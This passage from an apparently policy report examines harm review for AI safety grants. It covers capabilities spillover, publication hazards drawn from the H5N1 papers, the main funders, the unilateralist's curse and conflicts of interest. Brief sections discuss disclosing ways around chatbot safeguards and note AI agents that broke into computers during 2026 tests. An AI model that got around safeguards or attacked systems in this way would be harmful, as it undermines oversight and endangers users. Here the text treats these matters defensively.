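The effect is small because extra safety work adds little to a much larger research effort. If each unit of safety work advances capabilities 0.2 times as much as a unit of capability research, the total that drives capabilities rises from 51% of computing power to 52.9%. Progress depends on the square root of that total, so research speeds up by 1.8%, and the takeoff period ends about six days early. Even if safety work advanced capabilities as much as capability research does, the takeoff period would end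 less than a month early under the same formula.

But spillover has a large effect on which policy is best. A regulator who knew about it could lower the risk by about 5.4 points by dividing computing power differently, because faster progress gives customers better service sooner and leaves room to move more of their computing power to safety. In this model, the right response to spillover is to do more safety research. This result is of little use to a private grantmaker, who can't reallocate a company's computing power, but it does count against refusing safety projects merely because they have some spillover.

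The model supports Christiano's view that incidental gains from safety research are small on average. The evidence is weak, because Gan chose the 0.2 instead of estimating it. He also used an AI model, Claude, to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, which weakens the evidence further, though he checked the output himself. Finally, the model treats all safety research as equally prone to spillover, while the concern about human feedback is that one project can matter more than hundreds of others.

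The most serious gap for a grantmaker is that the company's computing power in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever its researchers discover, so no discovery can attract another $10 billion. Gan's small numbers therefore apply to a project that makes research slightly more efficient, but not to one that could produce a popular new product or draw in new competitors. For a project that could do either, the funder should record separate guesses for the chance of success and the size of the effect, with reasons for each, so that someone who disagrees with one can change it without redoing the rest.

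## Judging what is dangerous to publish

Estimates of acceleration are guesses, but funders have firmer guidance on whether publishing a result would help somebody do harm. Biologists have debated this question for decades. This part of the biosecurity precedent fits AI safety grants best, because the hazard in both fields is information, which can spread without a laboratory.

### The bird flu papers

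In September 2011, Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta about his experiments with H5N1 bird flu in ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus did not pass between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar results. The US government had funded both projects, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

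The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed both papers. In December it recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the possible benefits, such as new vaccines or better monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the security risk. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports, however, that the board's chair said it had no intention of keeping the details from people with a legitimate need to know.

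Fouchier wanted to publish everything. He thought scientists monitoring flu in affected countries needed to know the exact mutations so that they could recognise a dangerous strain and stamp it out. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than engineering bird flu, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself. It voted for full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The board was judging revised drafts, so the reversal doesn't prove that its first decision was wrong.

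The board had few good options because it became involved so late. The experiments were finished, Fouchier had announced his result, and the board had no legal power over the journals. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was also no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission because of the risk of misuse.

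In 2013 the US health department began considering whether results could be safely published when it decided what to fund. Epstein lists seven criteria that grants for making H5N1 spread through the air between mammals then had to meet. One was that researchers expected to share the results widely enough to benefit global health. Another was that the type of funding allowed oversight of how they communicated those results. An experiment whose findings would have to stay secret therefore could not be funded. An AI funder can apply the same test. If a project would reduce risk only once its results were public, but they would be too dangerous to publish, the funder should fund a different project.

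Biology funders now look for a publication plan before they award a grant. Under NTI's guidance, the plan should identify the sensitive data, specify who approves their release and include measures against misuse. If the applicant has no plan, the funder helps write one. Under the U.S. government's July 2026 policy, a risk mitigation plan can include alerting journal publishers before submitting a manuscript. If a journal asks, the authors must also describe in their cover letter any limits their funding placed on information. The policy is much weaker on journals, which "could consider" stricter review than usual. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's outright. On that reading, publication plans will mostly matter for less extreme work.

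### Who gains from a publication

AI researchers had a similar dispute in 2019. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the danger. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

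Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether these arguments work outside computer security. They compare how much a publication would help people misuse the knowledge with how much it would help others defend against that misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a funder has to weigh those separately.

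On the attackers' side, publication changes little if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

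Whether attackers can use what they read also depends on whether they understand it, what else they would need, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. A published detector design, for example, can show people how to avoid detection. Publication helps most the people who could apply a result but couldn't discover it themselves. Who they are depends on what researchers release. An idea alone mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

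A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, draws more people into looking for a remedy, and concerns a problem that has one. The remedy then has to reach everybody at risk, which can be slow and expensive. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

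The table applies these questions to three cases. The AI case is an example from Shevlane and Dafoe, in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone.

| | Genetic sequence of a dangerous virus | Software flaw | Method for faking voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Rarely, if finding it takes laboratory experiments | Often, because new flaws are plentiful | A few states might, but most criminals would not |
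| Could they use it? | Only with laboratory skills and materials | Often easily, once someone has written the attack code | Easily, if the code or trained model is public |
| Could defenders act on it? | Sometimes, but there is still no vaccine for HIV | Yes, a patch removes the flaw | Partly, because attackers can train fakes to get past detectors |
| How fast? | Often years for a new vaccine | Often weeks, followed by automatic updates | Slowly, because people have to stop trusting voices |

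Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders because a patch is quick, complete and easy to distribute. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as recognising a colleague by voice. Even a good detector of faked voices might be impractical if using it meant monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

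This is a good reason not to copy the habits of computer security, but it doesn't apply equally to all AI research. The main examples given for it involve faking text and voices, whereas AI agents that break into computers, as several did during tests in 2026, exploit flaws that software companies can patch. A reviewer should therefore ask what the misuse would exploit, since computers are much easier to repair than social habits or immune systems.

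### Interpretability methods

A method for seeing how a model reaches its answers rarely helps anyone carry out an attack. The worry is capabilities spillover, in which safety research helps AI developers build more capable models, so developers are the readers who matter. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their questions also apply to unintended harm, if careless or hurried users are considered instead of attackers.

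The argument among researchers sharpened in 2023. H3, a language-model design, alarmed some people in AI safety, who saw it as a capabilities advance that came from interpretability work. Their concern helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), a forum post on which findings researchers should share. One commenter thought publishing would mostly help capabilities, because improving models was easier than understanding them and attracted far more people and money. The commenter preferred invitation-only workshops.

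*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, written by a supporter of the field, presents secrecy as a trade-off and leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The author wants researchers to keep quiet about any understanding that could significantly advance the most capable models. They could still share it freely within a network of people from different organisations who have committed not to use it to advance those models. The author accepts that this would slow the research.

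Others think researchers should withhold a result only if they have a specific reason to think it is dangerous. A commenter on the 2023 post gave nuclear fission as an example of a finding with a visible path to a bomb, and saw no such path from interpretability in general. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which is about H3, another commenter recalled earlier papers that credited interpretability for an advance. As far as the commenter knew, none had contributed to a leading model, but the commenter still didn't favour publishing everything. So few advances of any kind last that the record is weak evidence, and a single lasting one could have a large effect.

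*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, offers some evidence on the other side. It defends the field against the charge that it is useless, and credits the study of attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that determine which other words affect how it processes each word, with numerous fundamental improvements. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since the essay counts informal analysis as interpretability research, while many people would call it engineering.

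Publishing is the better default for an ordinary interpretability grant, because the benefit to other safety researchers is fairly certain and the spillover is speculative. But the reassuring record comes from methods that explained only a little about how models work, so it is weak evidence about a method that explains a lot, which is the case that worries advocates of secrecy. A funder can allow for this with the kind of pause plan that NTI recommends, under which the grantee would stop and notify the funder if the work showed how to make a model more capable by changing its design or training.

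### Weaknesses in deployed models

A grantee who finds a way around a commercial chatbot's safeguards is in nearly the same position as someone who finds a software flaw. If only one company runs the model, the company can block the attack for all users at once. The grantee can warn the company privately, set a deadline and then publish. One of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 noted that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month.

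This approach works less well if the weakness comes from the way the model was trained. The company can block one wording of the attack, but others will get through until it trains the model again. The approach also fails for models people have already downloaded, because nobody can update those copies. In either case, the grantee can publish a description of the weakness and how often the attack succeeds, and give the working attacks only to developers and vetted researchers. If the same attack works on several companies' models, all of those companies need the warning before any of them announces a fix.

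Publishing a defence can also do harm. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered out the articles that its detector recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

### Tests of biological misuse

The biosecurity rule applies almost unchanged to a project that tests whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the danger lies in the project's materials rather than its headline result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several such published results. In one study, novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In another, the best model answered 43.8% of difficult laboratory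 questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own areas of expertise. A regulator can use these numbers, but an attacker learns little from them except that AI might help. The attacker would gain much more from the model's answers, a successful laboratory procedure or a model trained on pathogen data.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new biological data into five levels, based on how much the data would help an AI model learn dangerous skills.

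| Level | Examples | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals or plants | Managed, with records of who uses the data |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses might cross into people | Only for people with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
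| 4 | Data on virus variants with enhanced spread, severity or immune evasion, from families likely to cause pandemics | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

Approved researchers send their code to run in the secure environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. Models trained on the most hazardous data have to stay inside too. A grantee testing for misuse could similarly publish the success rates, show the questions to vetted researchers, and keep the complete procedures and any specially trained model in the secure environment.

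Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the scientist in charge classify the data before collecting any, and that a committee check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major outbreak. The rules would cover private as well as public research, unlike most American biosecurity policy.

There is still little scientific evidence behind the levels. Two biological AI models did worse on virus tasks when their developers left certain virus data out of training, which suggests that access to data matters. But researchers later trained one of them, Evo 2, on data from 110 harmful human viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Leaving data out of a model's training therefore does little if the data are still public. Bloomfield and colleagues also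 acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn dangerous skills from ordinary genetic sequences alone.

Jassi Pannu, a co-author who also contributed to NTI's guidance, had already asked Congress for a government framework on biological data in her December 2025 testimony (Pannu, 2025). Two months later, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quoted her as saying there was still no expert-backed guidance on which data were risky, so some AI developers were making their best guess. She wants legitimate researchers to have access to risky data, but not through anonymous downloads. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues add in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that attempts to restrict scientific information face practical and legal obstacles, and they recommend concentrating on the few capabilities that could lead to a pandemic.

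### How long secrecy helps

Withholding pathogen data can keep it scarce for years, because producing similar data takes expertise and expensive experiments. AI findings are harder to keep scarce. The leading companies may already know them, since they have more staff and computing power than any grantee and don't publish everything they learn. If so, withholding a training method won't slow those companies and will only keep it from smaller developers, academics and outside safety researchers.

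That companies already know a result is a better argument for publishing it than the claim that another group will publish soon, because the people of most concern already have the knowledge. But it is hard to prove that they do. A reviewer can ask whether a company had a commercial reason to look for the result and whether finding it took unusual insight. A simple, profitable improvement is probably known already. If the result is a weakness in a company's safeguards, the grantee can ask the company whether it knew. If it knew and did nothing, publication may be the only way to put pressure on it.

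Secrecy also loses value because open models, which anyone can download, tend to match the best closed models within months. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 within about eight months of OpenAI's announcement. If a grantee finds that a closed model can help plan an attack, an open model will probably soon be able to do the same, without the company's filters or monitoring. Withholding the finding until then is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time, for example to improve the screening of DNA orders.

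In specialised biology, open tools are often already available. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers were apparently not restricting the riskier tools more. Withholding information about what an open tool can do protects people only from attackers who haven't thought to try it.

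A restriction on an AI finding should therefore have an end date, usually within months. Restrictions on pathogen data can last much longer if they are reviewed regularly.

### What secrecy costs

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness gives the public some view of what AI laboratories are doing, which people need to hold the laboratories to account. Outside scrutiny matters a great deal for safety tests, because developers and regulators rely on the results. If the questions in a test are secret, nobody outside the project can tell whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the questions were badly written.

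Restricted access also gives power to whoever controls it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe NIH committees that decide who may use human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. A small AI funder could easily repeat these mistakes, particularly if it restricts a result that embarrasses one of its own grantees.

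The publication plan is the place to deal with this, before the funder pays. For an AI safety grant, it should state:

- which of the findings, methods, code, data and trained models the grantee will publish, and which the grantee will restrict
- whom the grantee will warn first, and how long they will have to respond
- which outside researchers can see everything, including at least one with no stake in the result
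- when each restriction ends unless someone gives a reason to renew it
- who decides what to do about a finding that nobody expected

Most applicants could answer in a sentence, because they will have nothing to withhold. If an applicant does have something to withhold, the outside researcher needs access to the materials while the project is running, since a test is much easier to correct before anyone has relied on its result.

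## Who reviews when the funder is private

A grantee writes a publication plan only if a funder asks for one, and the other checks also depend on the funder asking. In American biology, the government can require these checks because it pays for much of the research. It doesn't have that leverage over private foundations, and private money pays for most AI safety grants.

### How far the US rules reach

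In July 2026, the U.S. government banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In a footnote to the ban, it accepts that it would need further laws to stop everyone in the country from doing or funding such work. A group of agencies will explore how to manage the risks of privately funded research.

Until then, the policy covers privately funded research only indirectly. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences has to check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Once a year it must tell its main federal funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous work funded by others, and the agencies include this in their reports to the White House. The government "strongly" encourages these institutions to prevent and stop dangerous work that it doesn't fund. Institutions with no federal money don't have to report. The government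 encourages them to set up equivalent oversight and warns that if they don't, it may affect whether they can get federal money later.

A foundation could therefore pay a university for an experiment that NIH is forbidden to fund, and the policy's firm requirement would be that the university identify and report the work. Few universities would want to file that report, because they depend on the agency that reads it. A company that never expects a federal grant has much less to worry about. This gap is old. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the NIH guidelines at the centre of American biosafety policy apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants.

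NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* is a voluntary attempt to bring biosecurity safeguards to philanthropies and investors, which NTI says often have few or none. Funders who sign promise to review proposals before funding them, check on grantees afterwards, write a plan for doing both, put a named person or team in charge and share their methods. An AI funder could adopt these promises almost word for word. But there is no penalty for breaking them, and NTI lists only three signatories: the Global Health Security Fund, Sentinel Bio and the vaccine funder CEPI, which helped launch the Compact in 2024.

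Either approach would probably be less effective in AI safety. Many grantees are individuals or small non-profits with no federal grants to lose, so a rule tied to public money wouldn't apply to them.

### Who pays for AI safety work

The most complete public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a grants platform, is one of the funders on the list, and many of the figures are its own estimates.

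| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Not stated | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not stated | $100 million |
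| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | Almost none | $11 million |
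| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | Not stated | $10 million |
| Manifund | Donors who use the platform | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donations | $1.2 million | $4 million |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million.

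The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals include some grants for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at 86%.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, became the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. The old fund's outgoing managers attributed its closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The new fund had not made any of its grants public by 1 November.

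The table omits the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund because the fund appears to be winding down. It started in 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. It announced its latest grants in December 2025.

Public money is harder to count. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for outside researchers, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering university groups about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. The table leaves out governments, so it can't show their exact share. Still, governments would have to give well over $1 billion a year to match the private funders, and the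 schemes Manifund mentions are far smaller.

AI safety grants are therefore still mostly private. But private funders now include one with a commercial interest in the result, since the second-largest funder in the table owns part of an AI company.

### What the funders publish about harm

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), one of the smaller funders, has the clearest published policy. It grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund and is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. According to *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund's managers try to screen out grants with a high enough probability of doing serious harm. They are particularly worried about work that makes AI progress significantly faster and about the "safety-washing" of dangerous AI, which could make people complacent.

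One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. One objector can therefore stop a grant in a small group but not always in a larger one. If two managers give +5 and one gives −5, the average is 1.7 and the grant fails. If four give +5 and one gives −5, the average is 3, which is enough if the threshold is 2.5.

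A single score also mixes benefit with harm. A harmless, fairly useful project and a brilliant one with a large capabilities spillover might both get +3, so a later reader couldn't tell from the scores which grants had worried the managers. Scoring harm separately would fix this with little extra work.

Coefficient Giving has published much more about its strategy than about screening grants. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* quotes a colleague who wrote in 2020 that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would make a good outcome more or less likely. The organisation responded to this kind of uncertainty by funding people who disagreed with one another. This diversifies its grants, but a mixed portfolio can still contain a harmful one, and the essay doesn't describe a step for finding it.

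Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, while the federal review body in biology has a target of 90 days per project. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, predicts that each new member of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff will move more than $30 million in the first year.

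Coefficient Giving argues for speed on the grounds that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow. That's a good reason not to copy the 90-day wait. Most of its grants carry no special risk and would gain nothing from it. But if only two people need to approve a grant, they should both answer the same written questions about harm, because there may be nobody else to notice what they missed.

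Some rejected applicants complain that the large funders have no written scoring system. The head of a Washington advocacy group used to score applications for homelessness services, where every criterion was worth a published number of points. The group's rejection letters from several of these funders contained no scores or benchmarks. One fund manager replied that no functional fund has formal criteria. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would do things just to earn points, such as holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff.

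The critic has an obvious grievance and overstates his case a little, since Coefficient Giving does publish criteria for its AI governance grants, including whether applicants are aware of the risks. But he would let a grantmaker overrule the points with a written explanation, which answers much of the worry about rigidity. Although his argument is about choosing the most useful projects, it is stronger for assessing harm, because an applicant who changes a project to get a better harm score, say by isolating the agents it tests, has usually made the project safer.

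### One optimist is enough

A careful funder can refuse a harmful project, and another funder may still pay for it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each makes an imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. The action happens if any one of them thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is also the one most likely to be too high. In one of the paper's examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon get out.

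Suppose five funders independently consider a harmful project and each has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one approves is about 41%. In general, if *n* independent funders each make the mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that each funder approves by mistake | 5 funders | 13 funders | 40 funders |
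|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 12% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 23% | 55% |
| 10% | 41% | 75% | 99% |

Manifund's table lists 13 funders. About 40 people can approve a Speculation Grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast-track award, and each has a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that the fund evaluated had received a Speculation Grant. If all 40 people saw a harmful proposal, each would have to judge it correctly about 99% of the time to keep the chance that at least one approves it to a third. In practice, most of them will never read a given proposal, so the real risk is lower.

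The calculation also wrongly assumes that funders make their mistakes independently. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient Giving, Lightcone Commons and part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, and he also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. If all five funders always thought alike, the chance of a mistaken approval would be 10% instead of 41%. If they thought alike half the time, it would be about 25%. Shared views weaken the curse, but they also mean that when the funders are wrong about a grant, none of them refuses it.

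A project's cost also affects how much one funder's refusal matters. Coefficient Giving's refusal might end a project that needs $50 million, because perhaps half a dozen funders could pay for it, but a project that needs $50,000 could go to almost any funder in the table. Testing an agent with poor containment or publishing a way to train models more cheaply could easily cost that little, so funders can't treat small grants as safe.

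Some of the field's newer systems give a proposal more chances at funding. Lightcone Commons, for example, imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. This saves applicants a lot of work and helps good projects that one funder overlooked. It also helps harmful projects that one funder rightly rejected, unless the reason for the rejection is imported with the application.

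### Sharing refusals, deferring and using a common reviewer

Funders could agree that one refusal binds them all, but this would create the opposite problem, because one funder's mistake could leave a good project with no money from any of them. If each of five funders has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful, the chance that at least one does so is again 41%. The table compares this rule with others, assuming five independent funders who each misjudge 10% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones.

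| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can approve alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One refusal binds all five | 0.001% | 41% |
| One common reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority rule does best by a wide margin, but it takes five reviews of every project and loses much of its advantage if the reviewers share the same blind spots. That's too much work for an ordinary grant, but it may be worthwhile for the few that a risk screen flags.

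An easier first step is to share notes on refusals. NTI suggests, but doesn't require, that members of the Compact exchange records of research they have decided not to fund. AI funders already share recommendations. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists organisations that the fund's advisers think other donors should support. Funders may not share refusals as readily, since disclosing one may hurt the applicant, whereas a published recommendation helps.

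The notes should cover only projects that a funder refused because of possible harm, and give the reason, the date and the version of the proposal. A bare list of rejected applicants would be useless, because most rejections have nothing to do with harm. Grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications in its first round, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down good proposals in favour of its most important ones. The notes should also be private, and applicants should be able to correct them, so that a researcher who has since isolated a risky test from the internet doesn't lose every later grant over the first design.

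If a funder wants to approve a project that another funder has refused, that refusal is a good reason to call the other funder. Four refusals are a good reason to refuse the project too. Suppose that one in 20 projects at this stage is harmful and that every funder is right nine times out of ten. If one funder approves and one refuses, their opinions cancel out and the chance that the project is harmful is back to 5%. If one approves and four refuse, it rises to 97%. Funders who never saw the proposal, or who rejected it as dull, don't count as refusals here.

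Funders who always defer to the majority will miss some of the best grants, because those grants look odd to most people. The Long-Term Future Fund was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of that kind of public communication. The ARM Fund now considers this one of the better grants in its managers' history. Funders can avoid some of these losses by deferring only on the question of harm and judging the benefit themselves.

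The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something close to a common reviewer in 2026. According to its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*, it asked outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants, or to abstain. Nine took part, and four of them are publicly named, including the Center for AI Safety and the research group FAR AI. Their opinions informed the decision about which grants to process but weren't binding.

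Early messages described the panel as a body that could approve or veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company running the process, later called this a miscommunication. Its chief executive said the round's process as a whole had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund didn't go through. The panel may not have been responsible for any of this. Still, if a grant falls through after a negative opinion, the applicant can't easily tell whether that opinion was non-binding or a veto. A common reviewer should have a written role before the first proposal arrives, and applicants should receive the reviewer's reasons.

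Choosing reviewers was also awkward because, in such a small field, it's hard to find someone who understands a project and has no stake in whether it gets funded. FAR AI has received a grant from the Frontier Model Forum's fund, and organisations like it often compete for money with the applicants they would be judging.

### Conflicts of interest

Public funders have this problem too. NIH pays for a large share of the world's biomedical research and has also run much of the system for overseeing it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the overseer should be neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. The July 2026 policy partly meets this standard, since members of the independent review body must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision on each grant. Members of the local committees must also be free of conflicts,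 but the committees belong to the institutions seeking the grants.

An agency that reviews its own grantees is likely to be too optimistic about the science, but it gains nothing if a virus escapes. If a safety project makes an AI company's models more capable, a review should count that as a harm, but a donor with shares in the company can profit from it because the shares may rise.

Several of the main donors have held shares in AI companies. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, in which Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. This doesn't show that any of them judges grants badly. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which are unlikely to benefit an AI company's shareholders. A donor with strong views can also make the opposite mistake and see dangerous spillover in every useful result.

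The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct interest, since its wealth depends on OpenAI. One of the company's co-founders runs its AI resilience programme, which covers model safety. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them, according to Manifund. Without the list, outsiders can't check whether the grants favour research that OpenAI could sell.

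ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* warns that AI companies have a reason to prefer safety measures that also improve their finances, and to play down risks that would embarrass them. The ARM Fund had its own interest in making this argument, because it was raising money as an alternative to the companies. Its evidence was that the Frontier Model Forum's fund concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities and neglected more basic research. But such tests can also embarrass a company, so the fund's choice of topics is only weak evidence of bias.

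Funders have tried two ways of dealing with company money. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. This rule is simple and easy to check, but applying it across the whole field would shut out the OpenAI Foundation and several backers of the British government's Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving announced a narrower approach in October 2026. When it or Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, invests in an AI or biosecurity company, the shares go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither funder profits if the company does well. This policy covers only the two funders' investments, so shares that a donor bought personally would need a separate rule.

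Selling or giving away the shares is the better remedy if the donor will agree to it. If not, the funder can at least keep people with a conflict of interest from making the judgement it would distort. Before each risk review, the donor, the grantmaker and any outside reviewer should state in writing whether they own part of a company that could use the results, or expect to work for one. Anyone who says yes can still advise on the science, but someone else should decide how much the project would help the company. At a foundation with a single donor, every employee depends on that donor, so the person who decides this has to come from outside. Several funders could share the cost of a few such reviewers and pay them the same fee whatever they conclude.

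## Setting conditions when harm is slow and shared

Reviewers judge a project before it starts. After that, a funder depends on the conditions of award, the duties written into the grant agreement. The U.S. government sets strict conditions for biology. These would suit the testing accidents of 2026, because someone can stop an AI agent that is attacking a real system. They fit capabilities spillover and acceleration poorly, because those harms develop over years and have many causes.

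### What a biology funder can demand

Under the U.S. government policy of July 2026, researchers must keep comparing their work with the policy's definitions throughout a project. If the project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency and the institution within 24 hours. If it has only become potentially dangerous, the researcher should still halt it and inform the agency, but there is no deadline. Researchers must also report any change in the project's aims, key personnel or institution.

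In its yearly check of each reviewed project, the institution also assesses whether the risk mitigation plan is still adequate. In a negative declaration, researchers state that their work needs no special review. The independent body can audit up to 25% of these declarations a year but does not have to audit any.

A researcher who breaks these rules can immediately lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also attribute the violation to the institution. In a client alert, the law firm Butler Snow warns of possible liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly. Agencies have until 16 January 2027 to write these terms into their awards.

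Failing to recognise and report dangerous work is enough to trigger any of the penalties, without proof that anyone was harmed. An AI funder can copy this by penalising grantees for hiding results. It is much easier to prove that a grantee hid a result than that the result sped up AI.

The terms still assume an event that somebody can recognise. Under the draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), institutions would report confirmed or potential laboratory infections, any release that could endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest biosafety levels. A worker who pricks a finger with a contaminated needle knows what happened and when. The terms also assume that a laboratory is responsible and has records of who handled the virus, and that the harm appears soon. Most infections cause symptoms within days or weeks, while the grant is still running and the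 agency can still withhold money.

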